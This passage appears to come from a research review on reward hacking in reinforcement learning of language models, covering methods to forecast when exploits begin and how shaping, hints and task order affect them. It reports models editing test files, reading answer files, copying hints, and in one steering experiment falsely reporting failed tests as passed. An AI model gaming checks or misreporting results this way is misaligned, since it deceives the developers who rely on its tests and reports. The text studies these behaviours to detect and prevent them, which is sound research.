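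Thaman's results show how testing only on standard tasks could mislead a developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had exploit rates of zero on the standard tasks, but 1.8% and 1.2% on the hard ones. A fairer comparison would choose tasks for each model so that all models have the same success rate. A weak model can also look honest because its attempts to cheat fail, which is why Khalifa and colleagues count exploits only among solutions that pass the visible tests.

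Impossible tasks remove part of the confound, since no model can solve them honestly. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on such tasks, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On CheatBench, where overall scores range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, Phan and colleagues report that earlier models cheated less even when they found an opportunity. Newer models probably find the same tasks easier, so the confound would have hidden this increase rather than caused it. Phan and colleagues list task difficulty among the factors that still need investigation.

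### Activations that track a task going badly

A model usually has no measure of a task's difficulty in advance, but it does see how its own attempt is going. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for a trace of this in the activations of three open models, chiefly Qwen3.6-27B. They had the models write stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or merging code, going either well or badly. The stories contained no cheating, and the prompt told the models not to use emotional words or state how the task was going. Subtracting the average activations gave a direction,

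$$v_{\text{bad}}=\bar h_{\text{badly}}-\bar h_{\text{well}},$$

from which the researchers removed components that also varied in neutral dialogue. How far a later activation points along this direction is its *task badness*.

To check the measure, they showed the models a message saying that a fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but not with the number of seconds.

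They then tracked Qwen on impossible coding tasks from ImpossibleBench. In runs that ended in cheating, average task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' overall size during the ten turns before the first edit to a test file. It barely changed in runs that stayed honest. After cheating, it fell to 0.8%, close to its level on a solvable task, while honest runs that kept failing stayed at 5.6%. The rise separated cheating from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.77, meaning that a randomly chosen cheating run had a larger rise than a randomly chosen honest run 77% of the time. No fixed level gave a useful alarm, because 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which others cheated.

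The researchers also used *steering* to test whether the task badness direction causes cheating. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it works. On one task that Qwen cheated on 97% of the time, subtracting task badness at a quarter of the activations' size reduced cheating to 39%. Subtracting the same amount of a direction for desperation reduced it to 64%, and subtracting one for the task being impossible reduced it to 80%. On another task, adding task badness raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

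At moderate doses, the steered model still identified the contradiction between the tests but kept trying honest fixes for longer. Doubling the dose eliminated cheating, but for a worse reason: in 13 of 20 episodes, the model repeatedly reported that a failed test had passed. Judged by the exploit rate alone, this would have looked like a complete success.

The moderate dose was about ten times the natural rise before an exploit, so ordinary changes in task badness probably explain only part of ordinary cheating. The results for the other two models fit this account less well. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the direction reduced exploitation from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it had no clear effect, and task badness was as high in honest failures as in cheating runs. In Gemma-4-31B, steering changed cheating on ImpossibleBench but not on a CheatBench task in which the agent could open a file containing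 a competitor's work. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that Gemma did not classify opening the file as cheating.

### Perceived failure or difficulty

Difficulty alone cannot explain the Qwen result, because a task's difficulty is the same in every run, yet cheating occurred in only some runs. Other evidence comes from models' behaviour after failed attempts. Gui found that coding models usually begin with an honest attempt and search the repository's history for the answer once that attempt stalls. In ImpossibleBench, letting models resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Phan and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 5, after seven rejected protein designs, wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs and then opened them.

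Other exploits come too early for repeated failure to explain them. In Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, half of the first exploits occurred in the first quarter of the run, perhaps because agents came across the extra folder while looking around. In one Wordle game, a model read the code, found that it had only two guesses, and responded to the expected difficulty by opening the answer file before guessing. Unlike difficulty, threats of punishment or replacement for losing changed models' exploit rates little, and they made Claude and Gemini exploit slightly less.

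Difficulty may lead to some exploits by making models perceive that they are failing. If so, a task's difficulty would add little to a prediction that already accounted for how badly the run was going. None of these studies compared difficulty and perceived failure as predictors on the same runs. A direct test would give models problems they can solve and falsely report that their correct programs had failed. If exploitation rose as much as it does on hard problems, perceived failure would be the better predictor. However, the false reports might also make models stop trusting the tests, which could change their behaviour for a different reason.

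An engineer can estimate a task's difficulty from earlier attempts before a run begins, but can measure task badness only during the run. In Qwen, the cheating runs separated from the honest ones on this measure about five turns before the exploit. That might be early enough for a monitor to interrupt a run, but it doesn't help engineers choose which tasks to train on.

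## Forecasting exploitation and comparing task orders before training

The simplest way to forecast exploitation is to sample from the model before training and estimate its exploit rate. This rate is somewhat informative, since the rarer keywords that Prime Intellect planted generally took longer to take over. But it did not determine the onset of exploitation in Deng and colleagues' coding task, where runs from the same model reached onset at very different steps depending on the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per problem and the learning rate.

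One possible reason is that, under the replicator equation for RL, rarity delays an exploit only modestly, so a moderate change elsewhere in the training recipe can outweigh that delay.

An exploit also spreads only if the grader accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies maths training in which a language model judges the answers and wrongly accepts some patterns. It forecasts which pattern will win from a score called exposure, which combines the judge's error rate on a pattern with how often the untrained model writes it. Suppose a model writes one pattern in 3% of its answers and the judge accepts 20% of those, while it writes another in 1% and the judge accepts 90% of those. The rarer pattern earns undeserved reward more often, in 0.9% of answers against 0.6%. In 5 of the 12 main runs, the winning pattern had neither the highest error rate nor the highest starting frequency.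 In six runs with two planted patterns, exposure correctly predicted both the winning pattern and the period in which it began to spread quickly.

A forecast can also take account of the planned amount of training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* counts the groups of rollouts in which a rare behaviour should succeed at least once. If one attempt at the problem in group $g$ uses the behaviour and wins with probability $q_g$, and each group has $N$ attempts, the expected count over the whole run is

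$$\sum_g\bigl[1-(1-q_g)^N\bigr].$$

In the paper's text puzzles, one in ten runs learned the behaviour when this count was about 10, half when it was about 35, and nine in ten when it was about 80. The formula also predicted that 15.1 of 20 longer runs would learn a behaviour that no shorter run had found, and 15 did. The behaviour was useful rather than an exploit, the models had at most 85 million parameters, and a lower learning rate raised the required count two- or threefold. The figure of 35 will therefore not carry over to a coding model, though the method of counting might. For an exploit that appears in 0.1% of rollouts, with 16 rollouts on each of 16 problems per step, the count rises by 0.256 per step and reaches about 51 after 200 steps.

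### How SimHack simulates a run

SimHack, Deng and colleagues' simulator, forecasts the whole course of a training run. For each training problem, it tracks the probabilities that a rollout solves the problem, exploits the loophole or does anything else, without modeling the network's weights. The starting probabilities come from 1,024 rollouts per problem by the model before training.

At each simulated step, SimHack takes the problems that the recipe schedules, draws the behaviour of each rollout at random from the current probabilities, and gives each rollout the advantage it would get from GRPO. It then updates the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch. For problem $i$, let $z_i^C$ and $z_i^E$ be the starting log-odds of a correct solution and of an exploit, each relative to the "anything else" category. Training adds offsets $\Delta_i^C$ and $\Delta_i^E$,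 which start at zero, and the current probabilities are

$$\operatorname{softmax}\bigl(z_i^C+\Delta_i^C,\; z_i^E+\Delta_i^E,\; 0\bigr).$$

Apart from a term that smooths the updates over time, the offsets change by

$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta+\rho\,(A\odot\Delta+b),$$

where $\rho$ follows the learning rate, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and SimHack calculates $A$ and $b$ from the sampled batch. The additive part $b$ can start a change on a problem where nothing has changed yet. The multiplicative part $A$ enlarges or shrinks changes that training has already made, so it has no effect at the first step.

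Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time and exploits it 0.1% of the time. If the exploit's offset reaches 4 and the offset for correct solutions stays at zero, the exploit rate is about 5%. The exploit rate reaches 50% when the exploit's offset is about 6.9.

SimHack also learns how practice on one problem affects the others, an effect that was assumed in the equations for a shared exploit. Each pair of a problem and a behaviour has a sender vector and a receiver vector. The signal $e$ from a batch is the advantage-weighted average of the sender vectors for its correct and exploiting rollouts. The additive update for behaviour $k$ on problem $i$ is the dot product $v_{ik}\cdot e$, where $v_{ik}$ is the receiver vector. A rewarded exploit on a grid-colouring problem can therefore raise the exploit rate on the binary-number puzzle. With 992 problems and two behaviours, the vectors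 replace a table of about 3.9 million separate effects.

Deng and colleagues fitted the vectors to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B, choosing the values that made the behaviour observed at each step most likely. They then kept the vectors fixed, replaced the starting probabilities with those of Qwen3-4B, and simulated each new recipe 100 times. This gave them a distribution of onsets without training the larger model.

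### How accurate the forecasts were

The full dataset has 325 training runs across 33 recipes. The main test used eight recipes for Qwen3-4B, with ten real runs of each. Two recipes had random problem orders. The other six put easy problems first, put exploit-prone problems first or last, used 32 or 64 rollouts per problem, or lowered the learning rate. As a baseline, Deng and colleagues estimated each onset from five real runs of the target recipe. They scored both forecasts against the other five runs and averaged over 100 random splits.

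| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss on the 20th percentile of onsets | 7.9% | 8.3% |

The baseline's error measures how much two sets of five runs differ by chance. If both sets are equally noisy, even a forecaster who knew the true median would miss a five-run median by roughly 17% on average, so SimHack's 11.3% probably includes some luck. Both methods had zero error on the recipe with the lower learning rate, probably because most of its runs never reached one half and such runs are counted as reaching it at their last step. Over the other seven recipes, the average error was 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the baseline.

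The 20th percentile is the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset. It matters to a developer who wants to stop training before an unlucky run starts exploiting the shortcut. SimHack's estimate of it was barely better than one based on five real runs.

However, it took much less compute. The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours. A single run of the 4B model took about 49, so five real runs of all eight recipes would take about 1,960. The actual saving is smaller, because estimating the starting probabilities also took about a million rollouts, though fewer might be enough. About as many rollouts are used in 20 average training runs at the default settings, but the estimates didn't require updating the model.

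SimHack has narrower uses than its accuracy might suggest. Its sender and receiver vectors are specific to individual problems, so it cannot simulate a recipe that adds new problems. It also needs a detector for the exploit and reference runs in which the model learned to use the exploit. The dataset covers only two loopholes, writing a fake test function and hard-coding sample outputs, and the test on hard-coding used a single problem order. A developer who can detect an exploit this reliably could penalise it instead, but Deng and colleagues argue against relying on penalties because a model may learn to hide the exploit from the detector.

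### More rollouts per problem

Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 can make exploitation begin at an earlier training step. Deng and colleagues explain that a model is more likely to find a rare exploit when it makes more attempts. But raising the number of rollouts per problem also increased the number of attempts in each step. A step with 64 rollouts on each of 16 problems has 1,024 rollouts, four times the default, so an onset at half the step number would still come after twice as many attempts.

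*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* kept the total number of attempts fixed and found the opposite effect. Nine of ten runs learned the rare behaviour with groups of 4 or 16 attempts, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. A second success in a group adds little, because the group already favours the behaviour. A developer with a fixed number of rollouts therefore has no good reason to expect smaller groups to be safer, and they might be riskier.

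### Comparing task orders

Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to choose a *curriculum*, meaning the choice and order of the training tasks. They simulated four standard orders (random, easy problems first, exploit-prone problems first and exploit-prone problems last) and several hand-designed ones. They then ran real training with the four standard orders and four hand-designed orders that looked promising in simulation. The rank correlation between simulated and real median onsets was 0.79.

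The selected orders reached onset, the point at which exploits became dominant, 96.6% later on average than the standard ones. Honest accuracy before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 40% to about 42%. The extra training time may explain this improvement rather than the order itself, but a developer who stops at onset would benefit either way. The paper describes the four orders only as manual designs, so it is more useful as evidence that order matters than as a guide to choosing one.

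Exploitation began earlier when easy problems came first than it did under many of the other task orders. Deng and colleagues tentatively attribute this to weak competition from correct solutions once training reaches the hard problems.

Other experiments support part of this. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* sorted maths problems into a hard pool, which the starting model solved 16.6% of the time, and an easy pool, which it solved 76.1% of the time. Exploitation occurred only on the hard problems, where an accepted exploit got about 2.6 times the advantage it got on easy ones. Wong and colleagues also saw less exploitation on an easier set of coding problems. These experiments suggest that hard problems encourage exploitation, but they compared different problems rather than different orders of the same problems, so they do not show that putting hard problems last makes exploitation start sooner.

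The equations for a shared exploit in fact predict the reverse. Suppose that the model's honest attempts at problem $i$ fail with a fixed probability $f_i$, and let $w$ be the weight of the exploit relative to all honest attempts. A batch of that problem then raises the exploit's logit at a rate of

$$\frac{f_i}{1+w}\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{w f_i}{(1+w)^2},$$

under the replicator equation and the plain gradient respectively. In both cases the problem contributes only the factor $f_i$. After one pass through the data, the exploit's growth therefore depends on the sum of the failure rates, which is the same for every order. An easy-first order postpones the failures, so the exploit should be *rarer* than in a random order until the end of the pass. Weak competition on the late problems would only make up for the slow start.

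Something else must explain the early onset. One possibility is that the optimiser in these runs rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a weak push towards the exploit may move the model further when few honest solutions push the other way. This would be a form of the competition that Deng and colleagues describe. Another possibility is that the task order changes how well the model has learned to solve the hard problems by the time it reaches them.

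The way they measure onset could also explain part of why it comes early. The exploit rate at each step is the share of rollouts in that step's batch that use an exploit. Suppose a model uses an exploit in 60% of its rollouts on hard problems and 20% on easy ones. A batch with equal numbers of each has an exploit rate of 40%, below the threshold for onset, while a batch of only hard problems has a rate of 60%. The same model would therefore reach onset under a task order that gives it the hard batch, but not under one that gives it the mixed batch.

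Researchers could check this by testing checkpoints from every run on the same sample of problems. If the easy-first runs still exploited sooner, researchers could copy a model just before the hard stretch and continue training one copy on hard problems alone and the other on a mixture. If the competition explanation is right, the copy trained on the mixture should exploit later, even after both have seen the same number of hard problems.

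### The usual case for easy-to-hard training

Developers often put easy problems first because a model that never solves a hard problem gets no reward to learn from. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, sorted tasks into four levels of difficulty and trained small models with GRPO. The table gives the accuracy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on the hard level of two tasks, Blocksworld (planning how to restack blocks) and Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle).

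| Training data | Hard Blocksworld | Hard Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 0% | 18.1% |
| All levels, mixed at random | 21.1% | 18.1% |
| All levels, strictly easy to hard | 5.8% | 31.5% |
| All levels, gradual shift to hard | 32.9% | 41.0% |

Easy problems clearly helped in Blocksworld, but a strict order did worse there than random mixing. The gradual schedule did best on both tasks, although the table gives its best result from three settings, and another setting scored only 2.0% on hard Blocksworld. The schedule numbers the levels $k=0$ to 3 and samples level $k$ with a probability proportional to

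$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_t-k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad x_t=3\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $t/T$ is the fraction of training completed. The best Blocksworld setting had $\beta=0.25$ and $\sigma=0.75$. One tenth of the way through training, it already draws about 4% of its problems from the easiest level, 35% from the next, 49% from the third and 12% from the hardest. A strict curriculum with four equal stages would still be using only the easiest problems.

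Parashar and colleagues moved on from trivial tasks quickly because they worried that a model trained on them for too long could come to prefer simple patterns or short answers that skip the reasoning. They call this reward hacking.

Other studies disagree about whether easy-to-hard training improves accuracy. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), it beat random order, and hard-to-easy training did worst. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained models on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Average accuracy was 44.8% with easy-first training and 41.2% with random mixing. But *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of puzzle, along with synthetic arithmetic problems, and found no consistent benefit. It compared increasing, decreasing and mixed orders across several models, with both supervised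 training and RL, and kept the number of updates fixed. Easy-to-hard training could still speed up learning, or help only larger models.

If a strict easy-first order also makes exploitation start earlier in other environments, a developer would probably lose little accuracy by avoiding that order. A gradual schedule is an alternative, since it keeps some easy problems in the mix when hard ones arrive. It would need to be tested with a loophole present, because these comparisons measured only how well the models learned the tasks.

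### A model's grasp of the loophole

A developer can also look for warning signs during a run. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested whether a model understands the gap between the proxy and the true reward before it starts to exploit that gap. They call this understanding PRIME.

They trained several open models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests, and ran their main analyses on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct. The loopholes were much like the three that Golechha and colleagues used, such as returning an object that counts as equal to anything. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same set of programs, which passed the incomplete tests but failed the full ones. They asked the model whether each program solves the task, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and what would explain any mismatch. Two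 other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which all three answers scored at least 4.

The model's assessments of correctness passed a threshold at about step 27, its predictions about the tests at step 47 and its explanations of the exploits at step 103. The combined score passed 0.35 near step 124, and the exploit rate reached a sustained 25% near step 164, about 40 steps later. Beigi and colleagues report that thresholds near 0.35 give the same ordering, but they call the threshold descriptive, so a new run won't necessarily give exactly 40 steps of warning.

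The score also provided information beyond the current exploit rate. For 200 checkpoints saved before onset, the table gives the average exploit rate 20 steps later.

| Current exploit rate | Low PRIME score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A model that rarely exploited but had a high score later exploited more than one that already exploited often but had a low score. However, this comparison does not hold the training step fixed. The score rises during training, and later checkpoints are closer to onset, so the step count alone might predict some of the same increase. A stronger test would compare checkpoints from the same step in runs with different onsets.

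If the reward is sound, a high score also does not mean that exploitation is about to start. When Beigi and colleagues switched an exploiting model to the full tests, its exploit rate fell from 40% to 3% while its score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they restored the faulty tests, and sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. The score therefore seems to measure how quickly a model could take up a rewarded exploit, rather than whether it will.

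The score is also a weak predictor of how exploit rates differ between models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ended with a score of 0.82 and an exploit rate of 48%, while the 14B Qwen model ended with a score of 0.78 and an exploit rate of 65%. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training limited how much the Llama model used what it understood, which fits the view that models differ in how readily they cheat.

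### Estimating the rate of unseen exploits

EleutherAI tried to measure exploitation while it was still too rare to observe reliably. Its method, *reasoning interpolation*, starts by training a copy of the model, called the donor, on examples of exploits that contain no written reasoning. The donor still writes reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning tends to lead to exploits. The researchers give the first few words of the donor's reasoning to the original model and let it continue from there.

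*Importance sampling* then corrects the estimate for how unlikely the original model was to begin that way. If $p(y_i)$ and $q(y_i)$ are the probabilities that the original model and the donor give to opening $y_i$, and $E_i$ is 1 when the completed attempt is an exploit and 0 otherwise, the estimated exploit rate over $m$ attempts is

$$\hat p=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

Suppose every opening has a probability of 1 in 100 under the donor and 1 in 1,000,000 under the original model. Each exploit then gets a weight of 1/10,000. If 30 of 100 attempts end in exploits, the estimated rate is 0.003%, and ordinary sampling would take over 300,000 attempts, on average, to produce ten exploits.

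EleutherAI compared its estimates with the rates it found by ordinary sampling as it trained GPT-OSS 20B.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Observed exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

Early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude, and a later one exceeded 100% because the formula does not cap the correction. The early estimates failed because the donor's openings did not match how the model usually arrived at an exploit. At checkpoint 15, 35 of the 56 exploits (62.5%) came from reasoning that never used a word such as "cheat" or "bypass". The model seemed to find these exploits by accident before it began to pursue them deliberately, so a method that searches for deliberate reasoning cannot establish that a run is safe.

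The slope of the estimates was more useful. EleutherAI tried to predict from the first few checkpoints which kinds of exploit would ever exceed a rate of 10%. The slope separated these from the rest with an AUROC of 0.90, which rose to 1.00 with slightly more data. With openings written by Claude, the AUROCs were 0.27 and 0.52, no better than chance.

This was an easy test, as EleutherAI acknowledges. It trained the model directly on examples of other exploits instead of using RL, and eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model that was learning to exploit from models that were not. Ordinary sampling would also have shown the overall rise, from 0.03% to 0.45% by checkpoint 15. Importance sampling is more valuable for the four kinds of exploit that did not appear in ordinary samples until checkpoint 25. These were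 generally more complicated than the early ones, which is some evidence that harder exploits emerge later.

### What each forecast requires

The forecasts differ in how much an engineer must know before using them.

| Forecast | What it requires | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Starting exploit rate | A detector for the exploit | Before training |
| Exposure | The exploit's starting rate and the judge's error rate on it | Before training |
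| Expected successful groups | The exploit's success rate on each problem, the group size and the length of the run | Before training |
| Description-length probing | Labelled examples of the target and the shortcut | Before training |
| SimHack | Starting solve and exploit rates for every problem, and earlier runs on the same problems that ended in exploitation | Before training |
| PRIME score | Programs that pass the proxy test and fail the true one | During training |
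| Importance sampling | Example exploits to train a donor, and the model's token probabilities | During training |

Each of these methods starts from an exploit that someone has already identified. EleutherAI forecast kinds of exploit absent from the model's training examples, but its donor had learned from examples of those kinds.

Only SimHack and description-length probing use both sides of the difficulty gap. The published tests of SimHack do not measure how much each side contributes to its accuracy. Refitting the simulator with the same starting solve rate for every problem and the exploit rates unchanged could help measure this. If its forecasts of task orders got much worse, that would be direct evidence that knowing which problems are hard for the model helps predict when it will start exploiting them.

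## Extra rewards, demonstrations and retraining meant to narrow the gap

An engineer who cannot close a loophole can still try to make the intended solution easier to reach, using bonuses for progress, hints or worked examples. Several methods from image classification instead make a network rely less on whatever it learns most easily. All of these approaches change what the model is rewarded for or trained to imitate, so each can also introduce a new exploit.

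### Bonuses for progress

*Reward shaping* gives an agent extra reward on the way to a goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. An agent trained on the game found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players. Krakovna and colleagues class the points as a badly designed shaping reward. The points were the game's whole score, not a bonus added to a reward for finishing, but the flaw is the same because the agent could collect them repeatedly.

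Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) gives a simpler case, in which a bicycle loses one point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If a designer adds three points for every move in the right direction, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so repeating the two moves forever earns more than reaching the goal. In 1998, an actual bicycle-riding agent did much the same, driving in circles around its starting point.

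Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a guess at how promising it is, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to each later step. Over a run that visits states $s_0,\dots,s_T$, the bonuses add up to

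$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and nothing the agent does can change that. The bicycle now earns three points for moving forward and loses three for moving back, so a round trip costs two points, as it did before shaping.

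The same argument works from any state. If $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, shaping changes it to $Q^\pi(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. The subtracted term does not depend on the action, so shaping does not change which action is best.

Other bonuses have no such guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that shaping rewards written by language models usually lack this form. A bonus given at every step can favour longer runs, and even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which behaviour scores best.

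### Why a safe bonus can leave the exploit in place

The theorem implies that potential-based shaping preserves any flaws in the original reward. Shaping lowers the value of every policy by the same $\Phi(s_0)$, so the difference between any two policies stays the same, and an exploit that was optimal before remains optimal. In the coding task of Deng and colleagues, a genuine solution and a fake test function earn the same reward, and they would still tie after shaping.

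Shaping can change which of the tied behaviours training reaches. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner receiving these bonuses makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates already include the potential. Shaping therefore gives some behaviours a head start. A potential that rises only along the route to the intended solution should narrow the difficulty gap, but one that also rises when code compiles would give the same head start to a program that compiles and returns 0.

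Potential-based shaping may not give methods such as GRPO even a head start. If the training software sums the shaping bonuses over a whole rollout, every rollout on a prompt gets the same extra $-\Phi(s_0)$, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. A group in which every attempt fails therefore still provides no training signal. To benefit from the potential, a developer has to assign credit step by step or give up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

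Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, gave up the guarantee. They built 1,170 long computing tasks, such as repairing six months of corrupted retail records, by generating the correct result first and then damaging the files. Software can therefore compare the agent's workspace with the correct one after every turn. The reward is

$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{pass}]+0.25\,\Phi(s_T),$$

where $\Phi(s_T)$ is the share of the work completed by the end. With eight rollouts per task and a solve rate of 5%, about 66% of groups contain no success. The progress term lets training learn from those groups by ranking the failures. One of the resulting models, TEV-27B, fully solved 65% more of the test tasks within five attempts than the model it started from.

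Any rollout that passes earns 1.25, more than any that fails, but a policy that sometimes passes can still average less than one that never does. A policy that passes 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.125, while one that reliably completes 90% of the work but never passes averages 0.225. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals are possible for policies that act at random.

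They also guarded the progress score against gaming by admitting a task only if 14 attempts to game the score all earned zero, and by keeping the score's code separate from the code for the final check. This separation could also help with loopholes, because an exploit that fooled only the final check would earn 1 point, while a complete honest solution would earn 1.25.

Progress rewards barely reduce the advantage that GRPO gives a lone exploit. Suppose one of eight rollouts fools the final check without making any progress, while the other seven attempt the task honestly and fail after completing 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of the work. The exploit's advantage is 2.61 with progress rewards and 2.65 without them. If progress rewards reduce exploitation, it must be because the model learns to do the task before it finds the exploit. Hu and colleagues' headline results are success rates,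 which don't show whether this happens.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extended the theory to exploration bonuses and proved that bounded potentials that only increase resist reward hacking. They define reward hacking as raising the total reward at the expense of the real reward, so their result covers exploits that the bonus creates and assumes that the real reward is sound. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) warns that a model may over-exploit a bonus during training even when the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. Its method caps the bonus and gives it only for correct answers, but an exploit that the checker accepts would also receive the bonus.

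### Credit for format and for single steps

Developers often give a small reward for an answer in the right format. If a well-formatted wrong answer earns $b$, a correct answer earns 1 and a badly formatted one earns nothing, the average reward is

$$b\,P(\text{format})+(1-b)\,P(\text{correct}).$$

With $b=0.1$, raising the share of well-formatted answers from 50% to 100% adds 0.05, while doubling a solve rate of 0.1% adds only 0.0009. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives the general result that a model tends to hack this kind of reward on problems that are hard to solve but whose answers are easy to format. This is the difficulty-gap hypothesis for one exploit, though it comes from a calculation rather than a comparison of training runs.

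Scoring each step of the reasoning gives more detailed guidance. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added the scores of a *process reward model*, a network trained to judge individual steps, to the reward for a correct answer. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct learned to pad its solutions with steps such as "Find known numbers", and later with single words and emoji. One padded solution scored 146 points. The model was less accurate after training than one trained on correctness alone.

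Gao and colleagues tested two repairs. *Clip* replaces a step's score $r$ with $\min(r-\eta,0)$, where $\eta$ is a threshold, so no step can earn more than zero. *Delta* rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, which bounds the total much as a potential does. Both made training more stable. Clipping still leaves some incentive for the opposite failure, writing too few steps, because an extra step can lose points but never gain them. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports this failure in a different set-up, where the method of calculating advantages penalised responses with more steps and the model learned to put everything into one very long step.

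### Hints and partial solutions

Hints make a hard problem easier without changing the reward. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) tested an image-and-text model on about 8,000 training problems, with four attempts at each. Without hints, the model failed all four attempts on 25.56% of the problems, and this share fell as the hints came closer to a full solution.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, put the opening of a human-written solution in the prompt and told the model to build on it. After training on both these prompts and the originals, the model could solve about 10% more of the hard problems without the opening. In theory, this should also discourage exploits, because GRPO gives a lone exploit a smaller advantage when some honest attempts succeed.

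When Qu and colleagues tried the simpler alternative of adding easy problems, training concentrated on problems the model could already solve, and progress on the hard ones stalled. Wong and colleagues found less exploitation on an easier problem set, but they changed the problems and gave no hints. A developer who adds easy problems might therefore get less exploitation but slower learning on the hard ones.

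A hint can also become the easiest way to earn the reward. In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) added a hint whenever every rollout on a problem failed. They compared four kinds of hint, from an abstract cue about the knowledge needed to the answer itself. The more directly a hint revealed the answer, the worse the model did on tests without hints. When the hint was the answer, the model often learned to copy it, even though the prompt told it not to accept the answer blindly. Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted the same exploit in their maths tasks, but here it was a side effect of trying to help the model.

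Abstract cues worked better, raising average accuracy over ordinary GRPO by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points on three models. With Llama 3.2-3B, giving hints on every problem instead of only on those the model failed reduced accuracy on a maths test from 58.0% to 53.1%.

Agents also copy hints. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gave models a list of the correct actions for household tasks, and 71–89% of the actions they took appeared word for word in the list. In a customer-service task, a model often skipped the work and told the customer that the operation was complete, quoting details from the hint. This earned no reward because the environment checked whether the database had changed, but it might have earned one if the environment had checked only the reply.

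*Steer, Don't Tell* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much apparent progress depends on this kind of leak. It used 197 maths problems that Qwen3-8B had failed 64 times each. The model continued its failed attempts after receiving a diagnosis of the error, written by a copy of the model with access to the solution. With this help, 68.6% of the continuations were correct, but they contained an average of 25 phrases listed as signs that the model was relying on the hint.

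Wu and colleagues then restricted the model to tokens (words or parts of words) that it gave a probability above 2% when it was not shown the diagnosis. The telltale phrases almost disappeared, at 0.02 per attempt, and the success rate fell to 5.7%. Some of the lost solutions may have been sound but unusual. Up to four rounds of this process still produced correct solutions to 147 of the 197 problems. After training on these solutions and more RL, the model averaged 66.8% on three maths competitions, against 61.9% with RL alone. Training on solutions written with the answer in view covered all 197 problems but reached only 62.0%. Worked solutions can therefore seem to make problems much easier while teaching the model little it can use unaided.

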